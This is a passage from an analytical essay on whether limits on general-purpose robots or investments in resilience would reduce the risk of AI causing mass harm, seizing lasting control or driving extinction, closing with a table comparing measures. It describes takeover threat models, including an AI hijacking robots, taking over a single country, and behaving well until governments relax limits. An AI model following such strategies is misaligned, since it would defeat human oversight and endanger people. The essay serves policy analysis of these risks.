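Defining a general-purpose robot would be at least as difficult. XDOF's robot arms could not unfold a T-shirt until a better model controlled them. A company could sell a million arms for packing boxes, and a software update might later enable them to repair machinery. Regulators would then have to restrict robots according to what future software might do with them, and those restrictions could cover much of today's factory equipment. If specialised robots took over much of the AI supply chain, a ban on humanoids would not cover them.

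Binder objects that production would move to wherever governments allowed it. Each government would have a strong reason to leave the agreement or cheat because it would fear falling behind, and a limit without China, the largest user of new industrial robots, would achieve little. An AI also wouldn't need robots in every country, as Turchin's scenario of a takeover in a single country shows. These problems don't rule out an agreement, but it would have to cover nearly every country with a large manufacturing industry.

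Limits would also deprive people of benefits. The International Labour Organization estimates that accidents at work kill about 330,000 people a year, and capable robots could take over many of the most dangerous jobs. Robots could also help ageing countries care for more people with fewer workers. A long worldwide ban might therefore lead to many deaths even if no AI ever tried to take over.

A narrower rule might keep people in a few essential parts of the supply chain, such as the manufacture of lithography machines, and allow robots elsewhere. It would be cheaper and easier to inspect. But if robots could already do those jobs, an AI could replace the people as soon as it stopped obeying the rule. The AI would depend on those people only if nobody had built suitable robots or trained AI to do the work.

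### Resilience instead of restriction

Kapoor and Narayanan prefer resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it, to nonproliferation, which means stopping dangerous AI from spreading. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they describe nonproliferation as brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint. They argue that controls on nuclear weapons are at least partly enforceable because bombs need enriched uranium, but that AI has no equivalent and rivals can match the best models within months.

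Their essay is about the misuse of AI models and does not discuss robots. The uranium comparison is less of a problem for limits on robots, because robots do need scarce parts and large factories. But motors and gears have far more peaceful uses than enriched uranium, so inspectors would have much more to monitor.

As evidence for resilience, Kapoor and Narayanan point to programs that search for security flaws on a scale no human could match. These programs have been freely available for years, and defenders have used them to fix their own systems. The transition was painful, though, and teenagers brought down major websites. Kapoor and Narayanan expect power grids, hospitals and small public agencies to be at real risk from AI too. They want governments to help these organisations test their defences with AI, and to reward people who report flaws.

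Making machinery more resilient would also mean maintaining relief valves, storing spare transformers and training staff to run plants by hand for more than a day or two. These measures would help against storms and human attackers too, so they would be worthwhile even if no AI ever attacked.

Kapoor and Narayanan concede that governments have neglected this work. It requires legislatures, agencies and many local bodies to cooperate, whereas a government can restrict a few AI companies much more easily. Limits on robots would not be as easy to impose, because countries would also have to cooperate with each other.

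### Effects on the three outcomes

The measures would affect the risks of mass harm, lasting control and extinction differently. The table gives a rough judgement of each measure, assuming that governments can enforce it.

| Measure | Mass harm | Lasting control | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent brakes and mechanical safeguards | Large reduction at protected machines | Little effect | Little effect |
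| Secure updates and connections | Makes mass hijacking harder | Helps unless owners hand over control | Helps unless owners hand over control |
| Bans on dangerous combinations in civilian robots | Limits what hijacked robots can do | Small effect if armies are exempt | Small effect if armies are exempt |
| Strict worldwide limit on general-purpose robots | Small effect | AI would still need human workers and guards | Delays the point at which AI can survive alone |
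| Resilience | Reduces damage from many causes | Makes it easier to refuse an AI's demands | Helps survivors, but less so against an AI with many robots |

Limits on robots would do little to prevent mass harm, because an AI could still act through people or existing industrial plants. Better safeguards at those plants and screening of DNA orders would address those risks more directly.

A limit on robots could make it either harder or easier for an AI to keep control. An AI that depended on millions of workers would be vulnerable to strikes and sabotage, but it would also have a stronger reason to control those workers. Preserving people's ability to run essential services themselves would help, because they could then switch the AI off without losing water and power.

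As a safeguard against extinction, a limit on robots would address the growth of an economy that no longer needs people, which the other measures mostly do not. It would not stop an AI that was indifferent to its own survival, or one that could build self-copying machines. It might also only postpone the danger, since an AI could behave well until governments relaxed the limit. But AI companies and governments could use the delay to find out whether the AI was trustworthy while it still needed people to keep it running.
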